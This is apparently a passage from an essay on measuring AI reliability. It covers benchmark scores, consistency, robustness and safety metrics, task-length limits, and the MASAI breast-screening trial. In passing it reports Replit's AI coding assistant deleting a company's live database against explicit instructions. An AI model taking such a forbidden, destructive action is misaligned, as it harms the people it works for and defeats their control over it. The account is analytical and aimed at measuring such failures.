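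"None" understates what the models can do, because Epoch AI had removed a task that AI could already do. Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, and staff now partly automate that step. Employees' first drafts presumably need revision too. The test shows that these models couldn't take over the remaining tasks unsupervised, but it doesn't show whether they fail more often than people do.

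Requiring a model to meet every criterion is also a severe test. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of a task's 20 criteria will meet all 20 only 36% of the time. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports an extreme case from AA-Briefcase, a test based on projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but met all of them on just 3% of tasks.

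Even when the standard is a professional's work, results depend heavily on the tasks. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. It scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which also counts work as successful if it is at least as good as a paid professional's, but uses real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and 3D design. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best model when the index began. Progress is fast, but a model that matches professionals on one set of tasks can still fail most of the projects in another.

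### Measuring reliability directly

Rabanser and colleagues propose 12 measures of an agent's reliability, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They were motivated by incidents such as Replit's AI coding assistant deleting a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it.

To measure consistency, researchers run each task several times and calculate the agent's success rate, p. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 30, while another has a 70% chance of success on every task. Both succeed 70% of the time, but the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.16. Users can learn which tasks to give the first agent, while the second might fail at any task. Models may well be more consistent than people, since inconsistency was the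 main reason Goldberg's psychologists were less accurate than formulas that copied them.

Robustness is the share of its normal success rate that an agent keeps after a small change, such as a reworded request, a reordered data file or a tool that stops responding. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. KataGo would score badly on predictability against the ring strategy, because it was almost certain of winning games it was about to lose.

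The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm results:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

Rabanser and colleagues' safety score weights harm by severity, with 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that causes high-severity harm on 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does one that causes low-severity harm on 4% of tasks. Most people would much prefer the second agent, since deleting a company's database is far more than four times as bad as a trivial mistake. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging hides rare disasters, but their safety score partly has the same problem.

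A February 2026 study of 15 models on two benchmarks found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy had risen much more. The study predates the current generation of models. It also excludes deliberate attacks, so a system could score well and still have a flaw like KataGo's.

Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* uses a simpler test of consistency, in which a model must succeed in all five runs of a business task. Claude Fable 5 did so on 57.8% of tasks, the highest score among 28 models. If it were equally likely to succeed on every task, its success rate would be about 90% per run (0.90⁵ ≈ 0.59). But its average success rate could be as low as 57.8% if it failed every run of the remaining tasks. Toloka sells AI data and evaluation services and designed the test, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

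Another common measure is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half of the time. Half is a low bar for unsupervised work. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any moment, and completes half of all eight-hour tasks. Its chance of completing a task that takes t hours is then 0.5^(t/8), which gives these limits:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
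|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 95% | 36 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 42 seconds |

Real models can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, and some long tasks are easier than some short ones, so actual limits may differ a lot from these. But a model that completes day-long tasks half the time may be reliable only on tasks that take minutes.

### When AI support meant fewer missed cancers

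Some of the best evidence that AI can reduce human failures comes from breast cancer screening. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists.

The software gave each woman's scan a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software also supported the radiologists' decisions. The trial therefore compared radiologists with and without AI, and it doesn't show how the AI would have performed alone.

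Gommers and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next scheduled screening. The share of cancers that screening missed fell by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The AI did not achieve this by flagging almost everyone, since 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a clear result in both groups. The paper also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

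The design makes this much stronger evidence than a typical win rate. Random assignment made the two groups alike, and the women were ordinary participants in a screening programme, so the trial tested the AI under the conditions in which it would be used. It measured failure rates in the same way with and without AI. Later diagnoses revealed the misses, so the result didn't depend on which report a judge preferred.

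Weaker study designs can give a different answer. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of AI working alone. The review scored how well AI and radiologists separated scans with cancer from those without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In studies where radiologists read a prepared set of standard mammograms, AI scored 0.87 and the radiologists 0.81. In studies that used radiologists' decisions from real screening, the two did about equally well. Radiologists may be less careful when no patient depends on the result, and a prepared set can contain an unusual mix of cases.

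Even MASAI leaves some doubt about the most important failures, interval cancers. Its detection and sensitivity figures imply about 1.6 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.8 without, or roughly 82 and 94 cases in groups of 53,000. That is about 12% fewer with AI, but chance could easily produce a gap of 12 cases. A rough 95% range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large increase, but it doesn't establish a decrease.

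Most of the improvement in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. If the rate of interval cancers had not changed, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to about 78%. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful, though some might have been safe to leave until the next screening or might never have caused harm.

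Researchers in Norway later compared the version of the software used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but it did no better on interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed (44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the old version).
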